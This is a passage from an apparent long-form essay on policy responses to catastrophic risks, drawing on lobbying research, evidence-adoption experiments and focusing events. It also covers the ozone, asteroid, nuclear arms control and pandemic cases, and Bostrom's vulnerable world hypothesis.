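About 60 per cent of the issues saw no change in four years, and money was a weak predictor of which ones would change. According to Baumgartner and colleagues, resources explain less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. The side that spent more on lobbying got what it wanted on 52 per cent of the 64 issues where they could compare the two sides, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions did so on 47 per cent.

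Money still makes a difference. In the researchers' statistical model, a side seeking change had a 17 per cent chance of some success within two years if its resources relative to its opponents' were at the 20th percentile, and a 32 per cent chance if they were at the 80th. Nearly doubling the chance of success is valuable to an advocate, even though many other things also affect the result. The advantage faded over four years.

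Money is a poor predictor of outcomes partly because both sides usually have it. Wealthy groups often work alongside poor ones, and a strong campaign tends to provoke a strong response. Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in resources. Policy changed on five of the 12 issues where the side seeking change was much richer, and on one of the seven where the defenders were much richer. Baumgartner and colleagues add that existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so groups that won long ago may now need only to protect what they have.

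Support from the White House made more difference than money. When the president's administration opposed existing policy, the estimated chance that the policy would survive two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent. When the administration defended existing policy, policy changed significantly within two years on only one of 18 issues. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, so these figures probably exaggerate their power, but it is still considerable. In one case, drug companies persuaded Congress to drop a provision that would have let other firms make cheap copies of AIDS drugs for Africa. President Clinton then introduced the provision by executive order, siding with activists who had far less money than the companies.

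Policies made this way are also easier to undo. In 1997 Clinton's Interior Department restricted the land that mining companies could use for processing ore, and the industry failed to persuade Congress to overturn the restriction. After 2001, George W. Bush's appointees rescinded it.

### Why policy stays put and then jumps

Defenders of an existing policy can block a change by defeating it at any one stage of the legislative process. Suppose a bill needs the approval of a committee and a floor vote in each chamber of Congress, and then the president's signature. If it has a 70 per cent chance at each of these five stages, and the stages are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. In practice, a bill that does well at one stage will often do well at the next, which raises its overall chance, but the Senate filibuster and the budget process add more hurdles.

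Defenders of existing policy also have an easier argument. They can raise doubts about an untested proposal, while its supporters have to show that it will work, that the country can afford it, and that Congress should deal with it now. Opponents of change almost always united behind existing policy, but supporters split into rival camps on 22 of the 98 issues.

When policy did change, it usually changed a lot. Of the 40 issues with any change after four years, 27 had significant change. Baumgartner and colleagues see this as evidence for punctuated equilibrium, the theory that policy stays stable for long periods and then shifts abruptly. Congress can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so problems build up while its attention is elsewhere. An effort strong enough to overcome the obstacles to change is often strong enough to win a large one. Sometimes legislators have no intermediate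 option. In 2000, for example, the House voted on permanent normal trade relations with China without considering any amendments.

Advocates sometimes win small policy changes. Supporters of hearing tests for newborns campaigned for about a decade before Congress funded 22 grants to states, worth roughly $150,000 each. They made much the same argument throughout, that it is better to find a hearing problem in infancy than when a child starts school. In this sample, a new argument rarely changed policy, though campaigners often hope that presenting an issue in a new way will do so.

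People who want nothing done about catastrophic risks usually have the advantage. A government that spends little on pandemic defences, or lets companies release powerful AI systems without a licence, can continue by doing nothing. The same inertia would protect a preventive law once Congress had passed it. It would also protect a bad law, so advocates of a hastily written restriction can't assume that someone will fix it later.

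### Whether officials act on research

Much of the case for preventing catastrophes comes from researchers, who may hope that officials will act on good evidence. Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini tested this hope in 2,150 Brazilian municipalities in *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). In one experiment, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs after learning them. They also valued studies with larger samples more.

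In a second experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters lead more people to pay their taxes. This raised the chance that a mayor's municipality would send such letters by 10 percentage points. That is a large effect for a single briefing, but the letters were cheap and raised revenue, and mayors could introduce them without a long political fight. Most measures against catastrophes cost money, and nobody can show within a year that they worked.

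Even officials who have tested a policy themselves often do not adopt it. In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 American cities had run with a team of behavioural scientists. Most tested small changes to letters and other messages to residents. The cities later used the tested messages in only 27 per cent of cases.

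When cities tested messages in trials, the strength of the results did little to predict which messages they kept. The best predictor was whether the trial had altered a message the city already sent. Cities adopted 67 per cent of those changes, against 12 per cent of the messages created for a trial. An improved version of an existing letter goes out again next year unless somebody stops it, while a new letter needs someone to find the staff and money. DellaVigna and colleagues did not randomly assign which trials used existing messages and which used new ones, so other differences between the trials may explain some of the gap.

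Another experiment was closer to national lawmaking. In *Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (2021), Max Crowley and colleagues put randomly chosen congressional offices in touch with researchers on child and family policy. Those offices later introduced more legislation that used research than the other offices did. Most bills never become law, so this may have had little effect on policy.

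These experiments suggest that information helps most when officials already have the power to act and need to change little. It would therefore probably help more with adding a new pathogen to an existing monitoring programme than with founding an international agency to inspect laboratories. None of the experiments dealt with extinction or other unprecedented disasters, for which researchers can offer forecasts but no trial results.

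### Policy windows and focusing events

Good proposals often wait years for a chance to become policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy to describe how that chance arrives. He identified three largely separate streams: people come to see a condition as a problem, specialists develop and revise possible solutions, and elections and shifts in the national mood change what politicians are willing to do. A policy window opens when all three favour the same action, and it may soon close.

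In Kingdon's account, advocates rarely create a policy window, but they can prepare for one by publishing proposals, answering objections and getting officials used to their ideas. He called this "softening up". When a window opens, officials want something they can adopt quickly, so they tend to choose from proposals that already exist.

Disasters create some of the opportunities for policy change. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied these "focusing events", which he defined as sudden, fairly rare events that cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Congress had been arguing about liability for oil spills for well over a decade when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year.

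Birkland found that a disaster was not enough by itself to change policy. An organized community of scientists and engineers pressed for better building standards and more research on earthquakes, and used each new earthquake to make its case. Hurricanes caused enormous damage, but no comparable group pressed for policies to address them, and Congress talked mostly about relief. Policy on unprecedented risks may be even harder to change, because the small community of specialists who study them can't point to regular, smaller disasters.

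Groups with unrelated goals also try to take advantage of policy windows. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, a trade association for makers of road signs asked for more federal money, arguing that Americans would need better signs to avoid traffic jams after a terrorist attack. Baumgartner and colleagues report that some groups succeeded in attaching their existing proposals to new security laws. The same could happen after an AI disaster or an engineered outbreak, and officials in a hurry might adopt a measure that does little to reduce the danger.

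Advocates can also change policy without a disaster, when an election brings in new officials or when Congress has to pass a large bill. They can attach provisions to such a bill, though usually only modest ones. Congress enacted its 2022 requirement for an assessment of global catastrophic risk as part of the annual defence bill.

### The odds for an advocate

A campaign to change federal policy on a catastrophic risk will probably not succeed in its first few years. Policy changed significantly on 17 per cent of the 98 lobbying issues within two years and on 28 per cent within four. These figures include changes that some advocates opposed, and every issue already had at least one established organization working on it. A new cause with few allies might do worse, and one with the president's support might do much better.

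Changing policy is also slow. On 62 of the issues, advocates were active both before and after the researchers' first two-year period. Even after the 2025 midair collision near Washington, negotiators in Congress took nearly two years to agree on better warning systems. Such delays are a serious problem when a danger may arrive within five years, so advocates have reason to look for actions that an agency or a president can take alone, even though the next administration may reverse them.

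Such campaigns can be worth funding even when they are unlikely to succeed. On the most cautious inputs, Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme would bring Americans about $246 billion more in benefits than it cost. A $10 million campaign for it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of adoption by 0.004 percentage points, or 1 in 25,000. This calculation assumes that their risk estimates are right and that the campaign does no harm elsewhere, but the required increase is so small that the conclusion would hold despite large errors.

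Finding out whether a campaign made any difference is much harder. In the earlier estimate, a strong advantage in resources is associated with a rise in the chance of success from 17 to 32 per cent. Even if the resources cause all of that increase, 17 of every 32 victories by well-resourced campaigns, more than half, would have happened anyway, and nobody could say which ones. When several organizations have worked on the same law, each can sincerely claim that the law would have failed without its help.

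Researchers could measure the effect of a briefing in Brazil because they had hundreds of mayors to compare. A study of campaigns would need about 360 with extra help and another 360 without it to reliably detect a rise in the success rate from 30 to 40 per cent. National laws on catastrophic risks are far too rare for that. Funders can still check smaller things, such as whether a bill contains an organization's wording or whether officials involved in the decision say that its advice changed their minds. Officials may give credit out of politeness, or may not know what they would have done otherwise, but their accounts are better evidence of influence than the fact that a law passed.

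## Four global hazards and what governments did about them

Congress can pass a law that binds every American company, but no legislature can pass one that binds companies worldwide. Reducing a danger that crosses borders usually requires several governments to act, and each is free to refuse. Each also has a reason to, because much of the protection it pays for goes to people in other countries.

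Governments have dealt with some of these hazards very well. They ended almost all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, found nearly all the largest asteroids that pass near Earth, and wiped out smallpox. Their record on other infectious diseases is much weaker, and in February 2026 they let the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expire.

### The temptation to let others pay

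Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they contribute to it, and if one person's benefit leaves no less for anyone else. The ozone layer is a public good for the whole world. A country that benefits from such a good without contributing is free riding.

Suppose ten similar countries all emit a harmful gas. Stopping costs a country 6 and improves the air by an amount worth 1 to each of the ten, including itself. The world gains 10 for a cost of 6, but the country that stops gets back only 1. The table gives one country's net gain, depending on how many of the other nine stop.

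| Other countries that stop | It stops too | It keeps emitting | It keeps emitting, and members restrict trade with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

A country that faces no trade restrictions gets a payoff 5 higher if it keeps emitting, whatever the others do. If all ten countries keep emitting for this reason, each gets 0, although each could have had 4 if all had stopped.

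The last column supposes that the countries that stop form a treaty and restrict trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 1 for every member. Joining is still a mistake when only three others have joined, but it pays once six have. Countries can therefore avoid the risk of going first if they agree that nobody has to do anything until seven have signed up. (The example leaves out the trade that the members themselves lose.)

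The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that the temptation to free ride depends on how countries' efforts combine. The ten countries face what he calls an aggregate effort problem, because the result depends on their total effort. Some other public goods need only a single best effort. If one country could protect all ten at a cost of 6, and the protection was worth 10 to each, that country would pay even if the other nine did nothing.

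Barrett's weakest-link goods depend on whichever country does least. If ten countries would each gain 10, but only once all of them had acted, each would want to act as long as it trusted the others to. Free riding is then less of a worry than a country being too poor or too badly governed to act. Barrett also has a category for mutual restraint, where countries need to refrain from something, such as using nuclear weapons.

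### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone there blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third.

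Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, promising to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Scientists had not yet settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole, though an expedition soon confirmed that chlorine was the cause. Governments tightened the treaty in 1990 and 1992, and rich countries ended almost all CFC production by 1996.

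This was hardly a sacrifice for the United States. Barrett's earlier book, *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), reproduces an official estimate that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, its benefits would still have been about $1.4 trillion. Ozone protection depends on aggregate effort, but the United States, the largest consumer of CFCs, had a very different payoff from the ten countries in the example.

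Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty gave them further reasons to join. Members had to stop buying CFCs, and later many products that contained them, from countries outside the treaty. The treaty would take effect only when at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. Barrett attributes much of the treaty's wide membership to these two provisions.

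Poorer countries also got ten extra years to comply, along with financial help. In 1990 rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund with $160 million for its first three years, and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which they did. Contributors have since paid in more than $4 billion, a tiny fraction of the benefits that American officials expected for the United States alone.

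Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that two-thirds of the world's ozone would have disappeared by 2065 without the treaty. Ozone should instead return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the UN-backed scientific assessment of 2022, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

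The size of the hole in any one year is a poor measure of this recovery. WMO (2026) found that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest by area since 1979, which the Ozone Secretariat attributes mainly to unusually strong and persistent winds around Antarctica that trapped cold air. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* reports that average ozone over most of the globe in 2017–2020 was still 2 per cent below its 1964–1980 level and had been rising by only about 0.3 per cent a decade. Its simulations suggest that rapid growth in rocket launches could cancel roughly a decade of that progress.

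The treaty also exempted chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would leak and that production would decline. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6 per cent. *Repair delayed* (Down To Earth, 2026), citing the same study, reports that this use of the chemicals grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Continued leakage at 3.6 per cent could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the tropics and polar regions by about seven years.

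Cheating has been rarer than this legal leakage, but it has happened. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Atmospheric monitoring made the discovery possible, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that governments meeting in Kigali in November 2026 could not agree on arrangements for new stations in regions with poor coverage.

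At the same meeting, governments gave the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years. The previous three-year package was just under $1 billion, then a record, according to IISD's *ozone cultivates synergies to tackle environmental challenges*. The treaty's expert panel had estimated a need of $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). The secretariat calls the $695 million adequate.

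Much of the fund's current work goes beyond ozone. Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to phase those down too. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world HFC production peaked in 2023. Extending a treaty that already had members, funding and atmospheric monitoring was easier than negotiating a new one would have been.

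### Asteroids

The physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter and two colleagues proposed in 1980 that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. Governments did little about the danger of impacts until July 1994, when fragments of a comet hit Jupiter and left dark marks as wide as Earth. That same month, a committee of the House of Representatives asked NASA to plan a search for large objects that might hit Earth. In 1998 NASA committed to finding 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide within ten years.

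It succeeded a couple of years late. A 2011 analysis of data from a NASA space telescope estimated that there were 981 such asteroids and that astronomers had found 911 of them, or 93 per cent. None of those was on course to hit Earth in the next century. Before the search, risk estimates had to rely on the average rate at which large objects strike Earth. Finding the asteroids eliminated most of that estimated risk, and what remained came mainly from the few dozen not yet found.

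Congress raised the standard in 2005. It told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, since one of that size could devastate a region. By 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of the roughly 25,000 that exist. NASA's inspector general reported in 2014 that the programme's annual budget had grown from $4 million to $40 million in five years, but that the agency would still miss the deadline. NEO Surveyor, a space telescope designed for the search, costs about $1.2 billion and was due to launch no earlier than 2027.

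NASA has also tested a defence. In September 2022 its DART spacecraft deliberately hit Dimorphos, a moonlet about 160 metres wide that circles a larger asteroid and was never a threat to Earth. The impact shortened the moonlet's orbit by about 33 minutes, and the mission would have counted as a success with a change of 73 seconds. It cost about $325 million.

Deflecting an asteroid depends on discovering it early. A push that changes its speed by one centimetre per second would move it about 3,000 kilometres in ten years, if the displacement built up steadily. Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so a push of that size might be enough with twenty years' warning but far too small with two.

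Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. A telescope in Chile found it on 27 December 2024, two days after it had passed Earth. By late January 2025 astronomers put the chance that it would hit Earth in December 2032 above 1 per cent, the threshold for a formal warning from an international network of observatories. The estimate reached 3.1 per cent on 18 February, the highest ever for an object of its size or larger, and fell to almost zero within a week.

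The estimated chance of impact usually climbs and then collapses as astronomers refine an orbit, so this pattern is not in itself a sign of a false alarm or a mistake. Suppose the first observations leave a band of possible positions 100 Earth-widths long, all equally likely, with Earth inside it. The chance of impact is 1 per cent. If better observations shorten the band to 32 widths and Earth is still inside, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Once the band is ten widths long, it will probably lie to one side of Earth, and the chance drops to nearly zero.

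No government had to restrict anyone or sign a treaty to produce this result. Observatories shared their measurements, and space agencies discussed possible missions without committing to one. But 2024 YR4 is only about 60 metres wide, and NASA's target covers asteroids of 140 metres or more. NASA could meet that target in full and still not know about many asteroids the size of 2024 YR4, which are large enough to destroy a city.

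Asteroid defence is Barrett's clearest case of a single best effort. The United States has paid for most of it and would have had good reason to do so even if other countries had contributed nothing, so free riding cannot explain why the smaller asteroids have still not been found. As with domestic prevention, a likelier reason is that few voters notice the work and no politician loses an election over a delay.

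### Nuclear war

Scientists who worked on the atomic bomb warned American officials in June 1945, before anyone had used it, that it would lead to an arms race. Governments did very little to limit the weapons until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The following year the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The test ban was also a response to years of public alarm about radioactive fallout, some of which had been found in children's teeth.

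Stockpiles kept growing for another two decades. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and about 12,200 at the start of 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists, a research group that tracks them. Most of the decline came in the years around the end of the Cold War, which suggests that better relations made the cuts possible, rather than the cuts improving relations.

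Some of the biggest cuts to nuclear arsenals needed no treaty. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons, and neither asked for inspections. Treaties on long-range weapons set equal limits, required each side to report what it had, and let inspectors check. Under a separate deal that ran from 1993 to 2013, Russia diluted uranium from about 20,000 warheads and sold it to the United States as fuel for power stations.

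These measures cost little compared with the weapons. A Brookings Institution study estimated that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on nuclear arms between 1940 and 1996. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office projected that the country would spend $946 billion on its nuclear forces over the following ten years.

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without an agreed limit for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of an informal deal to take no drastic steps for six months while talks continued.

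The talks produced no agreement. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump had turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits, and the US secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that included China. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026).

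Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, and that Putin said the statement had no ambitious goals. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, notes that the five main nuclear powers made a stronger declaration in 2022 and have held a dialogue since 2010 without tangible results.

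Including China makes an agreement harder to design. China had about 600 warheads in 2025, while Russia and the United States each had several thousand in military service. An equal limit set at the American level would let China build many more warheads, while one set at China's level would require Russia and the United States to give up most of theirs. China has long refused formal talks because its arsenal is so much smaller.

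The cuts since 1986 may also have reduced the danger by less than they reduced the number of warheads. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. They assumed that the two sides used about 4,400 weapons, well under half of the present world total. Other researchers think that less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere than the study assumed. Fewer warheads mean fewer chances for accident or theft, but the remaining arsenals could still cause a global catastrophe.

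No one can say how much arms control has lowered the chance of war, because the years without a war are consistent with a wide range of risks. Treaties gave each side reliable information about the other's forces, which reduced the need for worst-case guesses. The treaties no longer provide that information, although satellites still supply some of it. Countries may join a treaty on CFCs for fear of losing trade, but neither superpower has ever been able to impose a comparable penalty on the other. Each kept to the limits mainly because, if it abandoned them, the other might do the same.

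### Pandemics

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed eradicating it, and the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed, but the campaign had little money until 1967. More than 10 million people caught the disease that year. The last natural case was in Somalia in October 1977, and WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

Health workers stopped the smallpox virus from spreading by finding cases, isolating the patients, and vaccinating the people around them, so they did not need to vaccinate everyone. Smallpox suited this method unusually well. It infects only humans, it causes an obvious rash, and one dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat gave long-lasting protection. The campaign mostly relied on persuasion, though some teams in South Asia vaccinated people by force.

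Eradicating smallpox cost about $300 million between 1967 and 1979, including roughly $100 million from international sources. Barrett reports that rich countries alone then saved about $350 million a year, mainly because they could stop vaccinating their own people. Those savings covered the international contribution in less than four months. Eradication is a weakest-link good because every country had to stay protected until the last one was free of smallpox. This gave the United States and the Soviet Union a strong reason to help poorer countries during the Cold War.

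Polio shows that a few countries can delay the global eradication of a disease. Governments began their campaign against polio in 1988 and hoped to eradicate it by 2000. They have spent around $20 billion and prevented most cases, but wild poliovirus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Most people who catch polio have no symptoms, so health workers cannot trace it from patient to patient as they did with smallpox.

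A new disease is even harder, because nobody knows where it will start. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations, which now require countries to report dangerous outbreaks quickly and to maintain laboratories and disease surveillance. The regulations carry no penalties, and many countries never built what they had promised. In September 2019, about three months before COVID-19 appeared, a panel convened by WHO and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people.

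Measures of preparedness were poor predictors of how countries fared in the Covid-19 pandemic. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, ranked the United States first and Britain second among 195 countries, and both then had high death rates. The index measured laboratories, plans and hospitals better than it measured whether leaders would act early or people would trust them. WHO estimates that about 15 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have died without the pandemic.

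Developing a vaccine went far better than stopping the spread. A few companies with large government contracts had effective vaccines in use within a year of the virus being identified. Vaccine development needed only one effort to succeed. That success did not ensure that doses would be shared, and rich countries bought most of the early supply.

Detecting an outbreak depends on the country where it begins, and that country may suffer for reporting it. South African scientists reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days other governments banned flights from southern Africa. A country that expects such bans has a reason to delay its next report.

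WHO's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. It commits them to improve surveillance and to share technology and supplies more fairly, but it gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. They left the hardest part of the deal to an annex, under which countries would share samples and genetic data from dangerous germs, and participating manufacturers would give WHO access to 20 per cent of their vaccines, tests and treatments during a pandemic, at least half of it free.

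Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they have adopted this annex, and the agreement takes effect only after 60 countries have ratified it. Poorer countries want a guarantee before they hand over samples. Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu viruses in 2007 because it feared that companies would turn them into vaccines its people could not afford. Manufacturers and their host governments worry about open-ended obligations that might discourage research. The United States, home to many of those companies, did not take part in adopting the agreement and left WHO in January 2026.

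Pandemic preparedness is also underfunded. WHO and the World Bank estimated in 2022 that it would need an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding, but the fund that governments created to help fill the gap has raised only a few billion dollars in total.

### What made some hazards easier to handle

Barrett's classes fit particular tasks better than whole hazards, since a pandemic involves several tasks of different kinds.

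| Task | Whose effort decides the outcome | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ending CFC production | All producers and users together | Almost complete |
| Finding and deflecting asteroids | One capable country | Most large ones found, fewer than half of mid-sized ones by 2025 |
| Eradicating smallpox | The last country with cases | Complete since 1980 |
| Reporting new outbreaks | The country where one begins | Unreliable |
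| Developing a new vaccine | A few capable countries | COVID-19 vaccines within a year |
| Limiting nuclear weapons | Every nuclear-armed state | No agreed limit on American or Russian long-range weapons |

The classes explain why asteroid defence needed no treaty and why rich countries paid for vaccination in poor ones, but not why ozone depletion, an aggregate effort problem, produced the most successful treaty. Ozone depletion was easier to address because only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, those companies could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost, and the United States stood to gain even by acting alone.

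Climate change has the same structure without those advantages. Almost every business uses fossil fuels, replacing them costs far more, and most countries' cuts mainly benefit other countries. Governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992, only five years after the Montreal Protocol, but global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reached a record high in 2025. The cost of acting, and the paying country's share of the benefit, may matter more than which class a problem falls into.

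In all four cases, governments also did more after an event that frightened people without causing a global catastrophe. These focusing events were the Antarctic ozone hole, the comet that hit Jupiter, the Cuban missile crisis and SARS. The American ban on CFC sprays is a partial exception, because it rested on a laboratory finding and a theory. Governments may not get such a warning about every danger, and even when they do, it is not always enough, as with SARS.

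### Why four cases give no success rate

Historians can study these hazards because people survived them. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1983, no one would be left to count it as a failure of arms control.

If the efforts against ozone depletion and smallpox had failed, plenty of people would have survived to record it, so the successful outcomes are good evidence that those efforts worked. The absence of a large asteroid impact is much weaker evidence that searching for asteroids worked, because an impact was very unlikely in any single century with or without a search.

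The choice of cases creates a further bias. Writers return to the ozone layer and smallpox because they are famous, well-documented successes. Supervolcanoes get less attention partly because governments have done so little about them. Replacing ozone and smallpox with climate change and polio would make governments' record look much worse, while choosing dangers that officials dealt with quietly might make it look better.

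Four cases are too few to show much about how often governments succeed, even if they had been drawn at random. With two successes in four, the 95 per cent range for the underlying success rate would run from about 7 to 93 per cent. The cases are more useful as a source of questions about a particular proposal: whether one country could do the work alone, whether the countries that pay would recover their costs, whether outsiders would lose anything by staying out, and whether anyone could detect cheating.

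## The case for exceptional powers and the democratic objections

Governments that wanted to limit nuclear weapons or CFCs at least knew whom to negotiate with, because few states or companies made them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom bases his case for exceptional powers of policing and global government on the possibility of an invention that gives almost anyone comparable destructive power. His critics reply that such policing and government could themselves become a catastrophe.

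### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

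Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes such bombs possible. Building one turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. In that case, to persuade other physicists not to publish, Szilard would have had to tell them why, and physicists he had never met would soon have had the same idea. No government could have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

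The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. In the formal version, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has "sufficiently" left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means, as before, at least 15 per cent of humanity dead or a deep and lasting economic collapse. The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the way the world works now. It has three features:

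- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when the stakes are high, particularly when national security is involved.
- People and governments have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

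### Four ways to draw a black ball

In the glass-and-battery case, mass destruction becomes so easy that someone in the apocalyptic residual is almost certain to cause it. A deadlier weapon could be harder to make and still be a black ball. If five moderately skilled people needed a year to build one small atomic bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably last only a few years. Threats of punishment fail because some attackers do not care whether they are caught, and controls on materials fail if the ingredients are already widely available.

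A technology could also give powerful governments a reason to attack first. During the Cold War, both superpowers had missile submarines that were very hard to find, so neither could expect to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have survived largely unharmed, and each would have feared that the other was about to strike. Domestic laws are little help when governments are the danger, and a government that acted cautiously might only become the victim of the other's attack.

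Some catastrophes could result from many acts that each do little damage. Suppose a practice saves each person a small share of their income, but civilization collapses if half the world adopts it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half of humanity. His example is a climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than ours, so that it warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3. Voluntary restraint would not prevent the collapse, and national laws would also fail if enough countries refused to pass them.

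Finally, careful people could overlook an experiment's danger because their risk assessment contains an error. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists correctly calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Before an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, they predicted a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. A similar mistake in the earlier calculation could have ended life on Earth, with no chance to correct it and try again.

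### One person in a million

Making people less inclined to violence would help less than it might seem. Suppose a million people could each destroy civilization, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so.

Chance that nobody does: (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 = about 0.37

Chance that somebody does: 1 − 0.37 = about 63 per cent

If better education or psychiatric care halved each person's chance of destroying civilization, the chance that somebody did so would still be 39 per cent. The same reduction in the murder rate would be a triumph, but here it would still leave a terrible risk.

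How much the halving helps depends on how many people have the capability:

| People able to destroy civilization | Chance that someone does | After halving each person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 million | 63% | 39% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 99.3% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | almost 100% |

If all four rows were equally likely, the halving would lower the average risk from 68 to 61 per cent, a cut of about a tenth. Bostrom arrives at a similar figure, 5 to 10 per cent, by a similar route. Nobody can say in advance, even to the nearest factor of ten, how destructive a new weapon would be or how few people it would take to ruin civilization with it. (Real attackers would not act independently, since one attack might inspire others, so these figures illustrate the problem and do not forecast anything.)

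Secrecy is fragile for the same reason, even among well-meaning people. If 50 laboratories discover a dangerous method, and each has a 5 per cent chance of deciding that the benefits of publishing outweigh the risks, there is a 92 per cent chance that at least one will publish it.

### Preventive policing and global governance

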